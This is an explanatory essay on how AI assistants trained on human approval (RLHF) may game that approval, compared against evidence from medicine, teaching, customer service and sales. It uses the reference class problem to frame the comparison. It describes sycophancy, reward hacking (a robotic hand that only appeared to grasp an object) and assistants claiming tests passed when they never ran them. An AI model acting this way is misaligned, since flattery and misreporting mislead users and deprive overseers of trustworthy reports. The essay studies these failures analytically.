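# Which human occupations best predict how AI trained on human approval will behave

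## Training on approval, and the problem of choosing a reference class

Developers train language assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini partly on human approval. In the main technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs and pick the ones they prefer, and training then makes similar outputs more common. Approval is a useful but imperfect guide to quality, because people sometimes like answers that are wrong or bad for them. A system trained on approval may therefore learn to please people even when doing so doesn't help them.

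One way to guess how far that goes is to look at humans who also work for approval. Doctors, teachers and customer service staff (the service occupations) work for the patients, students and customers who rate them, and those ratings are one of several measures of their work. Advertisers, salespeople, political campaigners and entertainers (the persuasion industries) work for the purchase, the vote or the attention itself. The two groups suggest different futures for assistants, and a third view is that no human occupation is similar enough to forecast from. Few authors argue this as a dispute with named sides, but the choice is an instance of the reference class problem, an old difficulty in probability theory. A reference class is the set of past cases used to forecast a new one.

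### How approval becomes a training signal

RLHF starts with a model already trained to continue text from the web and other collections. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the rest of the process into three steps, which developers usually repeat several times.

In the feedback step, a person typically reads two replies to the same request and marks which one they prefer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes scales of five or eight points that run from strongly preferring one reply to strongly preferring the other. Before training, developers generally reduce these ratings to a simple choice between the two. The preferred reply can still be wrong, because it only has to seem better than the other, which may also be wrong.

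The next step replaces the person with a prediction. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each reply a score $r$ such that the scores reproduce the recorded choices as closely as possible. In the usual form, the predicted chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

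Equal scores mean even odds. If A scores one point higher, about 73 percent of people should pick it, and if A scores two points higher, about 88 percent should.

Finally, the developers adjust the assistant itself so that its replies earn high scores. They do not let it chase the score without limit. The quantity that training raises is, in simplified form,

$$\text{average score} \; - \; \beta \times \text{distance from the starting model}$$

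where the distance measures how much the assistant's spread of likely replies has shifted since this step began, and $\beta$ sets the price of shifting. With a high price the assistant barely changes. With a low one it can drift towards replies unlike any that people rated, where the reward model's scores are little better than guesses. Researchers have ways to measure how hard a given training run pushes.

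No human reads most of the replies in this last step. The assistant instead adapts to a reward model, which predicts what its raters would approve of. Training can therefore go wrong because people approve of something bad or because the reward model mispredicts their approval. A salesman can also misread a customer, but he deals with the customer directly.

Approval is also only one of the signals used to train current assistants. Developers write down principles and have a model judge replies against them, an approach that Anthropic introduced in 2022 as Constitutional AI. They also use automatic checks where the task allows. A program can compare a mathematics answer with the solution, and Lambert gives the example of a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must begin with the letter g, which a short program can verify. Many applications collect a thumbs up or down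 from ordinary users, or show them two replies and ask which is better. Whether a company trains on those clicks or only uses them to compare models varies by application. The proportions are mostly secret, so it is usually unclear how much of an assistant's training depends on approval. Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

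It also matters who gives the approval. According to Lambert, paid workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models. A paid rater who compares two answers to somebody else's question is in a different position from a user who has just asked about his own marriage. Lambert reports an open question, prompted by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a request should also judge the replies. Separating the two roles might reduce flattery, since a rater has less reason to enjoy a compliment meant for someone else. But it also makes long conversations hard to collect, because the person talking has to choose a reply before the conversation can continue.

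### Approval gaming and its four degrees

Approval gaming is raising a person's approval in ways that do not serve that person's interests. RLHF leaves room for it because, according to Casper and colleagues, the reward model learns from approval and has no access to an output's actual quality, so training can exploit any difference between the two. They describe an experiment in which people trained a robotic hand to grasp an object by judging flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like grasping in the images, so the raters approved. This could happen without any plan to fool the raters, because training reinforced whatever they approved.

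The best-known form in language models is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or good advice. Casper and colleagues note that models show it before any feedback training, which suggests that RLHF is not its only cause. They add that RLHF has not eliminated it and sometimes amplifies it, though the share due to RLHF was unclear when they wrote in 2023. Sycophancy ranges from needless compliments to the endorsement of dangerous plans, and a forecast that lumps these together is not much use. The scale below separates four degrees, with illustrative examples.

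| Degree of gaming | Everyday example | Counterpart in an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings inflate | A driver asks every passenger for five stars. The ride is the same as before. | It ends each answer with a request for a thumbs up. |
| Presentation changes to please | A mechanic washes the car before returning it. The repair is the same as before. | It wraps an unchanged answer in compliments and tidy formatting. |
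| Substance gives way to ratings | A personal trainer drops the exercises that a client dislikes, though the client came to get stronger. | It leaves out the objection that the user would not enjoy reading. |
| The worker deceives or manipulates the rater | A builder paints over a damp wall and tells the owner that it is dry. | It reports that a program passed its tests when it never ran them. |

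Seeking approval affects substance, and not just presentation, when it leaves the person with worse work. It becomes deception when the approval depends on the person not knowing what was done. A personal trainer who lets a client skip squats gives him a worse workout but doesn't deceive him, since the client knows he skipped them and is glad. A decorator who paints over a damp wall does deceive the owner, who would take back her praise if she saw what was under the paint.

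Some behaviour is hard to classify. Casper and colleagues report that models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, and that this can win them better ratings. Judged by its effect, a confident tone on a false answer belongs with deception because it leaves the reader believing something untrue, even though confidence looks like a matter of presentation. Judging by effect avoids having to settle whether a language model intends anything, but it also means that "deception" covers cases that might pass for an honest mistake in a human.

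How far approval training goes wrong depends on both how serious the assistant's failures are and how often they occur. An assistant that always adds a compliment and one that lies in one conversation in a thousand have gone wrong by different amounts, but an average rating would hide the difference.

### One man, several death rates

To forecast either part from human experience, someone has to decide which humans to use as the comparison. The English logician John Venn showed in the nineteenth century why that decision is difficult. He imagined John Smith, a thirty-year-old man with cancer who lives in India, and asked whether he would live another year. In Venn's made-up figures, 98 in 100 men aged thirty survive the year, compared with 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer. John Smith belongs to all three groups, and nothing about him makes one of them the right group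 for estimating his chances.

A natural response is to use the narrowest group available. Venn thought this was sound up to a point, but saw that each added detail shrinks the group until it has too few people to give a reliable rate, and eventually contains only John Smith. Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who named the problem, later recommended the "narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled."

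That rule works when one class contains the other. In Venn's harder example, the classes only overlap. Suppose that nine in ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, and that nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis) benefit from it. Both figures can be true, and without separate figures for consumptive Englishmen, they don't settle whether such a man should go. Venn conceded that anyone forced to choose would go by the man's illness rather than his nationality, but he added that this judgement draws on knowledge about health that the two figures don't contain.

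The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects other theories of probability as well as the frequentist theory, which defines a probability as a rate within a class and so obviously needs a class. The other theories define probability as a share of equally possible cases, as the support that evidence lends to a claim, as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, or as a person's degree of belief. Hájek found versions of each that have a reference class problem of their own. For example, the tendency of a set-up depends on how one describes the set-up. Some versions avoid the problem, such as a view that lets people believe whatever they like so long as their beliefs are consistent with each other, but Hájek objected that these leave it unclear why probabilities should guide what anybody does.

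Hájek thought that part of the problem dissolves. If every probability is a probability *given* something, then John Smith has one chance of survival given that he lives in India and another given that he has cancer, and there is no further "real" chance. The practical part remains, because an insurer still has to choose which number to base his premium on. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar point about medicine against the philosopher Jonathan Fuller, who had proposed treating a patient's probability as a degree of belief. Devanesan argues that this relabelling doesn't remove the real difficulty, because a doctor must still decide which objective considerations should settle the judgement.

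The same holds for assistants. There may be a good estimate of how much gaming to expect from a worker who resembles a tutor, and another for a worker who resembles a salesman. Someone deciding whether to trust an assistant's advice needs to know which estimate to use.

### Forecasting from past cases

Reference class forecasting, also known as the outside view, predicts how a case will turn out from how similar cases turned out. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* contrasts it with reasoning from the details of the case itself. For example, a team designing an academic curriculum can estimate how long the work will take from its own plan and members, or it can take the outside view and look up how long earlier teams took to design similar curricula.

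A prediction from a reference class is reliable only if the class contains many past cases that are alike in the respects that affect the outcome. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, gives the example of a surveillance video in which 18 of 20 cars ran a red light. That suggests a 90 percent chance for another car at the same junction, but a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 70 to 97 percent. With 180 of 200 cars, it would narrow to roughly 85 to 93 percent. Precision grows only with the square root of the number of cases, so ten times as many cars make the interval about a third as wide.

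Choosing a reference class requires judging which cases are similar, and similarity is hard to calculate. A post on the University of Kent's blog gives the example of estimating how likely a particular house is to burn down within a year. The house could be grouped with all houses in the United Kingdom, brick houses, houses with blue front doors, or brick houses in London with blue front doors. People immediately ignore the door's colour because they know it doesn't affect the risk of fire. Medical bodies make the same kind of choice with less certainty. The post cites British guidance from 2011 that recommended one type of drug as the first treatment for high blood pressure in people under 55, and another for older patients and for black patients of African or Caribbean family origin. Patients within each group differ, but the guidance used these groups because doctors have to prescribe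 something.

It is hard to find a reference class for AI assistants that is both large and similar to them. There are millions of teachers and salespeople, and a great deal of research on how ratings and commissions affect them, but they are human beings with reputations, consciences and rent to pay. Earlier language models that learned from approval are much more like assistants, but they are few and recent. Using a human occupation provides more cases that are less similar, and whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the differences affect gaming.

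### Can statistics choose the class?

Lawyers often face this problem, and some have looked to statistics for a rule. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, describes a plaintiff who blames a chemical spill for her cancer and must show that it doubled her risk. Her background risk is low if the court compares her with women under fifty with no family history of the disease, and higher if it compares her with smokers. Each side offers the class that helps its case, and people who predict AI behavior from human occupations can be accused of doing the same.

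Cheng's proposal is to treat the choice of a class as a choice between statistical models. A class that is too narrow resembles a curve that wiggles through every data point: it fits the recorded cases and predicts new ones badly, because it has absorbed their accidents. A class that is too broad resembles a straight line through data that bend. Statisticians have formulas for striking the balance. A common one, the Akaike information criterion, scores a model as

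$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$$

where $k$ is the number of adjustable quantities in the model, $L$ is the probability that the model gives to the observed data, and a lower score is better. Extra detail has to earn its place by improving the fit. Cheng is open about the limit of the method: it can pick the better of two proposed classes and cannot find the best one. For a court with two parties, he argues, that is enough.

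Franklin, replying to Cheng, prefers the simpler rule of using the class of cases that share all the features correlated with the outcome. His main example is Charles Shonubi, a heroin smuggler whose sentence depended on how much he had carried through New York's Kennedy airport on seven earlier trips when nobody caught him. The court estimated this from the average load of other Nigerian smugglers caught at that airport in the same period. Shonubi also had a day job collecting tolls on the George Washington Bridge, but no one thought toll collectors were a useful comparison, because only his smuggling was relevant to how much heroin he had carried.

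The rule fails when there is no data on the shared class. Franklin borrows the example of Jones, a Texan philosopher in an imaginary world where 99 percent of Texans and 1 percent of philosophers are millionaires, and nobody has counted the Texan philosophers. He calls this problem "unsolved." The two estimates conflict so badly that any blend of them is unreliable, and people can only argue about whether being a Texan or a philosopher has more to do with wealth.

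Sometimes one reference class is clearly better than another. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) recounts an incident at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where a white woman handed the historian John Hope Franklin her coat check and told him to get her coat. Most of the attendants were black and few members were, so she took him for an attendant. But every attendant wore a uniform, and he did not. Given his clothes, his race should have told her nothing more about his job. It would be useful to find a similar feature for AI assistants, one that predicts gaming so well that the name of the occupation adds no information.

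Roth and Tolbert's own contribution is to separate a single forecast from a large batch of them. For one individual they accept that data cannot pick the class. For thousands of individuals they show that two forecasting models cannot both stay consistent with the evidence and go on disagreeing widely. The proof is a procedure:

1. Collect the cases on which the two models differ by more than a chosen margin.
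2. Split them into those where the first model gives the higher probability and those where the second does, and keep the larger group.
3. Compare each model's average forecast for that group with what actually happened. The averages lie more than the margin apart, so at least one of them must miss the truth by more than half the margin.
4. Correct the model that missed, which always lowers its squared error, and start again.

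Squared error cannot fall below zero, so the corrections have to end. In the paper's worked example, two fairly accurate models agree within five percentage points on 95 percent of cases after on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 data points.

Nobody has a "tutor model" and a "salesman model" precise enough for this procedure, but its first step still applies. Researchers can look for requests on which the two precedents predict different replies and see how assistants respond. This is possible for assistants already in use, but a forecast about systems that do not exist yet has no outcomes to check against and is closer to the case of Jones.

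### A weak business plan

Suppose a user intends to leave her job and open a café. Her plan needs 300 paying customers a day to cover the rent, but the room seats twelve. She shows an assistant the plan and asks whether it is any good.

A tutor has reasons to be kind about a weak essay. He wants the pupil to come back and keep trying, so he praises the opening and gives a slightly better mark than the essay deserves. But an examiner will read the pupil's next essay, and a tutor whose pupils fail eventually has none, so he also has a reason to point out serious faults. If an AI trained on approval behaves like this tutor, it will game approval only through inflated ratings and pleasing presentation. It will give the user some encouragement and a verdict that is a little too generous, but it will still tell her that twelve seats will not serve 300 people.

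Now suppose the precedent is a café equipment salesman. He needs her to say yes this afternoon, and he loses little if the café closes within a year. He praises the concept and avoids the subject of the seats. If she raises it herself, he may say that plenty of small cafés manage those numbers, whether or not he knows of one. At that point he is deceiving her as well as leaving out substance.

Like the tutor, the assistant has been asked for a judgement and has no ovens to sell. Like the salesman, it is shaped by a process that rewards immediate reactions, and a thumbs up from a hopeful user doesn't show whether the café survived. The assistant therefore belongs to overlapping reference classes, as the consumptive Englishman does. Each occupation also varies within itself. A tutor whom parents hire for examination results works under different pressures from one whom the pupil books week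 by week, and the second may behave more like the salesman than like the first.

Which precedent holds matters a good deal to the user. If assistants behave like the tutor, she can learn to discount the warm opening and read on to the objection. But if they behave like the salesman, they will give the same praise to a sound plan and a hopeless one, and she can't recover the missing warning about the seats by discounting that praise.

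## The case for medicine, teaching and customer service

People ask AI assistants what a rash might be, why a proof fails, or how to get a refund for a cancelled flight. Doctors, teachers and customer service staff answer the same questions, which is the main reason to expect an assistant to behave like the tutor in the café example rather than the equipment salesman.

The task matters because it affects what people will approve of. A student who asks for help with algebra usually wants to understand it or to pass an exam, so a teacher can earn his approval by teaching him algebra. A patient with an infection wants to get better, so a doctor who cures her will probably please her. In these jobs, honest work is often the easiest way to win approval. A salesman with a bad oven doesn't have that option, because a customer who understood the oven would not buy it.

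The person who gets the help also rates it, at least where a company learns from its users' clicks as well as from paid raters. A customer knows whether her refund arrived, but a patient often can't tell whether the doctor chose the right drug, because the doctor knows more about drugs than she does. An AI assistant that explains a tax rule to someone who has never read it has the same advantage. This makes it possible to get a good rating without giving good help, so the service occupations are a fairer comparison than jobs in which the customer can check everything, such as cutting hair.

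Approval is only one aim in these occupations, as it is in the training of AI assistants. Hospitals also count infections, and schools set exams. These measures are useful for forecasting because researchers can compare how much people liked a service with how well it worked, and so estimate how much, if at all, pleasing people made it less effective.

### Medicine

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national American survey that follows each person for two years. In the first year, 51,946 adults said how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. They also rated all their health care from 0 to 10. The researchers combined these answers into one satisfaction score, divided people into four groups by that score, and looked at the care each group received in the second year. For the 36,428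 people who joined the survey by 2005, they also checked death records through the end of 2006, an average follow-up of 3.9 years.

The most satisfied group differed from the least satisfied as follows, after adjustment for age, income, insurance, smoking, illness and earlier use of care:

| Outcome | Most satisfied compared with least satisfied | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of an emergency department visit | 8% lower | 16% lower to no difference |
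| Odds of a hospital admission | 12% higher | 2% to 23% higher |
| Total spending on care | 8.8% higher | 1.6% to 16.6% higher |
| Spending on prescription drugs | 9.1% higher | 2.3% to 16.4% higher |
| Death rate during follow-up | 26% higher | 5% to 53% higher |

Doctors could produce this pattern by giving patients whatever they ask for. Fenton and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients often requested tests and treatments of little medical benefit, and doctors frequently agreed, which made the patients more satisfied. Unnecessary treatment carries risks, so satisfied patients might die sooner. Fenton and colleagues also cite a finding that doctors whose pay depended more heavily on satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for acute low back pain. This finding is better evidence of gaming than the survey, because it links the scans doctors ordered to how they were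 paid.

Fenton and colleagues tested whether serious illness explained the higher death rate among the most satisfied patients. Seriously ill people depend more on their doctors, may be more grateful to them, and are more likely to die whatever the doctors do. When the researchers left out people who rated their own health as poor and people with three or more chronic diseases, the difference in death rates grew from 26 to 44 percent. They also found that the most satisfied patients were in better health on average.

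That test doesn't fully answer the objection. The researchers counted chronic diseases from a list of eight, which included arthritis and high blood pressure but not cancer, and a count doesn't distinguish mild disease from advanced. The death rate also didn't climb steadily with satisfaction, as one would expect if pleasing patients harmed them. Only the most satisfied group stood out. The two middle groups had rates 8 and 2 percent above that of the least satisfied, which could easily be chance.

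*Satisfied to Death* (Friedberg, Safran and Schneider, 2012), a letter to the journal that published the study, suggested several methodological reasons why the result might be spurious. According to slides by Hays, a health researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, Xu and colleagues later analyzed the same data and separated the deaths that good medical care can prevent from those that it can't. Even for deaths that care could not have prevented, the most satisfied group's rate was at least 20 percent higher. Extra scans and pills are unlikely to have caused those deaths, so part of the original difference probably comes from which patients were satisfied, not from anything doctors did to please them.

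Other research suggests that satisfied patients get better care. A review by Doyle and colleagues (2013) found that good patient experience generally went with safer and more effective treatment. *Elements of patient satisfaction* cites Boulding and colleagues' finding that patients who were happy with their hospital care and discharge planning were less likely to be readmitted within 30 days. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* cites Tsai and colleagues' finding that, for major surgery, Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, spent $2,698 less per patient at hospitals with higher satisfaction scores. Most of the saving came from lower spending on care after the operation and from fewer readmissions.

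These findings may be compatible with individual doctors gaming their ratings. A well-run hospital can be both pleasant and safe, so its ratings will reflect its quality when researchers compare it with a badly run one. But a doctor at either hospital might still raise her own score by agreeing to a scan the patient doesn't need. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction* shows that satisfaction rose with both better health and higher spending among 10,157 American adults in 2010 and 2011.

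The most serious accusation against satisfaction scores in the United States is that they led doctors to prescribe more opioids. The 9.1 percent figure in Fenton's study covers all prescription drugs, so it can't show whether they did. In 2016 the agency that runs Medicare decided to stop using survey questions about pain control to calculate hospital payments, because doctors worried that the questions encouraged opioid prescribing. The agency also said it knew of no study linking the scores to opioid prescribing.

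On the four-degree scale, the best-supported finding is a loss of substance, with patients getting tests and treatments they wanted but did not need. The evidence for extra deaths is too doubtful to base a forecast on. Care can also lose substance when doctors avoid subjects that they have to raise but that patients may resent. Fenton and colleagues list drug use, missed medication and the risks of a requested test as examples, and suggest that weaker satisfaction incentives might make doctors more willing to raise them.

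A doctor can often refuse a request without losing the patient's approval. Fenton and colleagues cite research in which patients stayed satisfied after a refusal if the doctor took their worries seriously, but they add that such conversations take longer. A doctor with a full waiting room may find it quicker to write the prescription. An AI assistant isn't under that time pressure, which is a modest reason to expect it to handle refusals better than a doctor does.

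### Teaching

Students often choose their professors, so it is hard to tell how much a professor has taught them. If ambitious students pick a demanding lecturer, her classes may do well even if she teaches badly. Random assignment gives each professor a similar mix of students, so any large difference in how the classes later perform comes from the teaching.

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter*, studied 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students at random to classes in its compulsory courses. All professors of introductory calculus used the same syllabus and exam. The same professor marked a given exam question for every student, so a lenient professor couldn't do much to raise his own students' scores. Students then had to take more advanced courses that relied on calculus, even if they had learned little in the introductory one.

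The researchers estimated two effects for each calculus professor: the effect on students' calculus scores, $\lambda_{\text{now}}$, and the effect on the same students' scores in the later courses, $\lambda_{\text{later}}$. They related the two as

$$\lambda_{\text{later}} = \rho\,\lambda_{\text{now}} + \varphi$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the first effect that lasts, and $\varphi$ is any lasting benefit that the calculus exam failed to detect, such as a deeper understanding of the ideas. If everything that raised calculus scores had lasted, $\rho$ would be 1. The estimate was −0.14, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On average, professors who were good at raising calculus scores gave their students no lasting advantage.

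Students tended to prefer the professors who raised calculus scores to those who raised scores in later courses. When Carrell and West ranked the professors, student evaluations had a correlation of 0.36 with the effect on calculus scores and −0.31 with the effect on later scores. The professor who ranked last for later scores ranked sixth in the evaluations. Less experienced professors tended to raise calculus scores, while senior ones tended to raise later scores. One possible reason, which Carrell and West describe as speculation, is that the less experienced professors taught more closely to the exam, which all professors saw in advance. The effects were small. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised later scores by about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

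Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011), in *Evaluating students’ evaluations of professors*, found a similar pattern at Bocconi University in Milan, where most graduates enter the ordinary labour market instead of the armed forces. The university had randomly assigned the students who entered in 1998 to a new class for each compulsory course. Teachers who were one standard deviation better at preparing students for later courses received ratings about half a standard deviation lower, enough to move a teacher from the middle of the ranking to the 31st percentile. But teachers whose students did well in the current exam received higher ratings. Braga and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the 2014 journal version.

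Students at Bocconi filled in their evaluations before the exam, so teachers could not simply buy good ratings with good marks. Braga and colleagues think that the explanation is effort. In their model, a student's grade $x$ is

$$x = \mu\,h(e) + (1-\mu)\,\bar{x}$$

where $\mu$ is the share of real teaching in the course, $e$ is the student's effort, $h(e)$ is the grade that this effort earns, and $\bar{x}$ is the grade that anyone can get from being drilled for the exam. If the teacher only drills, $\mu$ is zero and everyone gets $\bar{x}$ without trying. The more real teaching there is, the more the grade depends on hard work, which weaker students find especially unpleasant. They then give the teacher a lower rating, even if they have learned more.

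Two other results fit this explanation. Ratings were closer to the teacher's measured effectiveness in classes with more high-ability students. Students also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days, although the questions were about the whole term, which suggests they were partly reporting how they felt at the time.

For many years universities could rely on a more encouraging figure from Peter Cohen, who in 1981 combined studies of courses that many instructors had taught in parallel. He reported a correlation of 0.43 between a class's rating of its instructor and its exam results. Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, argue that much of this correlation came from small studies. With only a few classes, chance can produce very large correlations. Two studies Bendig published in 1953, each covering five introductory psychology classes,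 found correlations of 0.89 and −0.80. Journals are also more likely to publish statistically significant results, and a small study needs a very large correlation to reach significance.

Uttl and colleagues collected 97 such studies. Combining them without correcting for this bias gave a correlation of 0.23, but the correlation in the largest study, with 190 classes, was only 0.04. After accounting for study size, they concluded that ratings and learning were not significantly related.

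These results are less bleak than those from Bocconi and the Air Force Academy, because they come from exams in the course students had just rated rather than from later courses. Training an AI on ratings that are unrelated to learning would waste effort but wouldn't tend to make its explanations worse, while training it on ratings that fall when students learn something lasting would. The evidence that ratings fall in this way comes from two selective institutions, and at one of them from a single calculus course.

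On the four-degree scale this is again a loss of substance, as when the personal trainer drops the exercises his client dislikes. It could come close to deception if students believe they have mastered calculus when they have only practised for the exam. But a professor can leave them with that impression without saying anything false, and may well share it.

These studies measured what students reward, but did not test whether professors change their teaching to get better ratings. Pellizzari has suggested that they do. WUTC (2014), an American public radio station, carried a report of his claim that evaluations may motivate the opposite of good teaching. But a professor who drills his students may do so because he likes teaching that way. This gap in the evidence matters less for AI assistants, because training makes highly rated replies more common whether or not the assistant is trying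 to get high ratings. The main thing to know is therefore what people reward.

### Customer service

In customer service, the clearest effect is on the ratings themselves. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) shows that buyers' average ratings of sellers rose substantially over time in five online marketplaces. Better service could explain some of the rise, but an earlier version of the paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributes at least 35 to 45 percent of the increase in one marketplace to raters lowering their standards.

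In their explanation, a buyer who gives four stars when most sellers have five will hurt the seller's business. Most people feel uncomfortable doing that over a minor complaint, so they give five. The average rises, which makes anything below five look even worse and puts more pressure on the next buyer. When the marketplace collected feedback privately, many buyers who had given five stars in public said they were dissatisfied. When it later made a new kind of feedback public, those scores began to inflate too.

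In this account, sellers don't have to do anything to raise their ratings, because buyers inflate them out of kindness or fear of retaliation. This is a poor guide to assistants, because few users worry that a bad rating will deprive a model of income. In the usual RLHF comparison, a rater also chooses between two replies, so even a generous rater has to rank one below the other.

Inflated ratings can also remain useful. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) models how eBay buyers learn about sellers and estimates that after 25 transactions, buyers have a better than 95 percent chance of correctly identifying a seller's type, even though the ratings are biased.

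Service workers also push up their own ratings. *10s are good*, by the management consultancy Bain, describes a repairman who fixed the writer's dishwasher and told him to expect a survey and that tens were good. The writer considered him highly competent and blamed the companies that tie staff pay to survey scores. This is the mildest kind of gaming, since the request didn't change the repair.

Other workers go further. Toister Solutions' *An Egregious Case of Survey Begging*, an article by a customer service consultant, mentions a shop manager who offered a 20 percent discount in exchange for a perfect score. It also notes how easily a cashier can tear the survey invitation off a receipt before handing the receipt to a grumpy customer. Removing the invitation deceives the employer who reads the scores, while the customer loses only the chance to complain. According to Lean Blog's *Car Dealer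 Service Departments* (2025), hospital staff sometimes hint to patients that a score of 8 will hurt the staff.

The most aggressive examples come from car dealerships, where the people asking for ratings are often salespeople, who belong partly to the persuasion industries. Drawing on 12 years in dealerships, Jones explains in *Why car salespeople beg for top customer survey scores* that a salesperson's pay, and sometimes their job, can depend on perfect scores. TrueDelta's *Automobile Dealer Sales Experience Survey Survey* (2007) describes salespeople who offered an oil change or a tank of petrol to customers willing to fill in the survey in the manager's office. In Consumerist's *Yet Another Car Dealership Begs For Perfect Survey Scores* (2014), a salesperson reports that a few answers of 8 out of 10 could cost an employee $100 on a sale. Customers who gave less than full marks told the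 same site that salespeople had accused them of taking food from the salespeople's children.

The remark about the children is hard to place on the scale. If low scores really do cut the salesman's pay, he is telling something close to the truth. But he is using the customer's guilt to get a rating that has nothing to do with the service, which is manipulation, the fourth and most serious degree. The customer still gets the same car, so gaming can reach the fourth degree without passing through the third.

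It is less clear whether surveys make service workers neglect the work itself. Syracuse University's *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (2026) notes that customers can rate only what they notice right away, and asks whether surveys lead employees to put visible friendliness ahead of technical quality. For example, a driver picking up her car from a garage can judge how she was greeted but not how well the brakes were repaired. Most of the examples of begging come from consumer sites and consultants, so they show that some workers do it but not how common it is.

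### The forecast for assistants

If assistants behave like service workers, they will be worse than the tutor in the café example, who still pointed out serious faults. Real doctors and teachers can lose approval by giving people what they need, so they leave some of it out. An assistant that resembled these doctors and teachers might praise the café, help with the menu, and mention the twelve seats only if the user asked whether the café could make money. If she did ask, it would answer truthfully.

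The studies also suggest where the losses will occur. People tend to give lower ratings to help that is unpleasant now and useful later, such as hard exercises or a refusal to order a pointless scan. An assistant trained on their approval is therefore likely to be too willing to write a student's essay for him instead of making him work through the argument. It will probably do better when the user soon finds out whether the help was any good. If a user asks how to reset a router, a pleasant answer that leaves her without internet is unlikely to win her approval.

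On average these losses should be moderate. The Air Force Academy's professors made a small but real difference to students' later scores, and the most satisfied patients in Fenton's study spent about 9 percent more on care. These results come from workers under the pressure that ratings currently put on them, and stronger pressure to win approval could have larger effects.

The final part of the forecast, that assistants will seldom deceive people deliberately, has the least evidence behind it. None of these researchers counted lies, and a doctor who lied convincingly would have scored well in Fenton's survey for explaining things clearly. The main support is the argument that service workers can usually earn approval honestly, together with the common impression that doctors and teachers who lie to be liked are exceptions.

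### Licences, conscience and long relationships

Another reason service workers seldom lie may be that lying has consequences for them. A doctor who deceives her patients can lose her licence, and most doctors would feel guilty about it. A family doctor will also see the same patient again next year, when the results of bad advice may be obvious to both of them. A language model has no licence to lose, nobody knows whether it has anything like a conscience, and it usually receives no information about how its advice turned out. If gaming is mild among humans because of these restraints, an assistant that does the same work without them could behave much worse.

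The restraints don't prevent everything. Licensed doctors ordered unnecessary scans, and professors at respected institutions got good ratings for teaching whose benefits didn't last. A doctor is unlikely to lose her licence over a scan for back pain, and a professor who prepares his students for an exam has broken no rule. The human evidence therefore already shows roughly what happens to the quality of the work when formal restraints are weak. Formal rules and conscience both discourage outright lying much more strongly, so their absence would matter most for deception, the part of the forecast with the least evidence.

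Customer service provides a rough test of the objection. A repairman may need no licence and may never see the customer again. If restraints were the whole explanation, repairmen should deceive their customers much more often than doctors do. Most reported cases involve begging, gifts and hidden surveys, which is mildly reassuring. But customers who don't know they were deceived can't report it, so complaints are a poor measure of how often deception happens.

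Assistants might game ratings even if they also lack the human reasons for doing so. The repairman asks for a ten because it affects his pay. A model has no pay, but neither did the robotic hand that fooled its raters. A conscience probably wouldn't have prevented this, because it works by making someone uncomfortable about a dishonest plan, and the hand didn't need a plan to fool them.

A better reply is that developers can replace some of the missing restraints. A model first learns from writing that includes the work of doctors and teachers who took their duties seriously. RLHF limits how far the model drifts from that starting point, so the model may keep some of the habits that conscience produces in people, though the same writing also includes plenty of sales copy. Written principles can prohibit flattery, as a professional code can, and a program can check whether the assistant's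 software passed its tests. How well the principles work depends on the model that judges replies against them, and that model can make mistakes.

A long relationship is harder to replace, because the café owner gives her thumbs up long before she knows whether the business will survive. The closest human equivalent might be a doctor who sees each patient once, by video, and collects a rating before the call ends. Fenton's patients, by contrast, were rating a year of care, so many had already had time to find out whether the treatment worked.

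## The case for advertising, sales, political campaigning and entertainment

RLHF selects replies in much the same way that an editor of a news website can select headlines. The editor can write several headlines for one story, show each to a different group of readers, and keep the one that gets the most clicks. She doesn't need to know why it got more clicks than the others.

The main reason to expect an assistant to behave like an advertiser, a salesman, a campaigner or an entertainer is that people in these jobs quickly learn what gets a response and keep doing it, whether or not it does the customer any good. A headline that loses its test can be gone by the afternoon. A salesman on commission learns almost as quickly, since a pitch that fails earns him nothing and he will probably try a different one on the next customer. A doctor gets slower feedback and can more easily ignore it.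 Her hospital might survey patients once a year, and by the time she sees the results she has forgotten most of the appointments and may carry on as before.

This can go wrong without anyone intending harm. Suppose a mattress company tests ten honest slogans, and customers happen to misread one as a promise of free delivery. That slogan sells the most mattresses, so the company puts it on every poster. The company now misleads its customers, although no one there decided to. The robotic hand that only seemed to grasp an object learned to do so in much the same way.

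Some people who study AI already make this kind of comparison. In KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026), a public radio report on chatbots that flatter their users, the University of Toronto computer scientist Ishtiaque Ahmed likens chatbots to social media, saying both create "addictive, personalized feedback loops that learn exactly what makes you tick." He thinks training a system to be helpful and harmless can accidentally make it a people-pleaser, and that developers may be giving up truth to keep users engaged. Ahmed is offering an informed analogy without measurements, so its value depends on what these industries actually do to their audiences.

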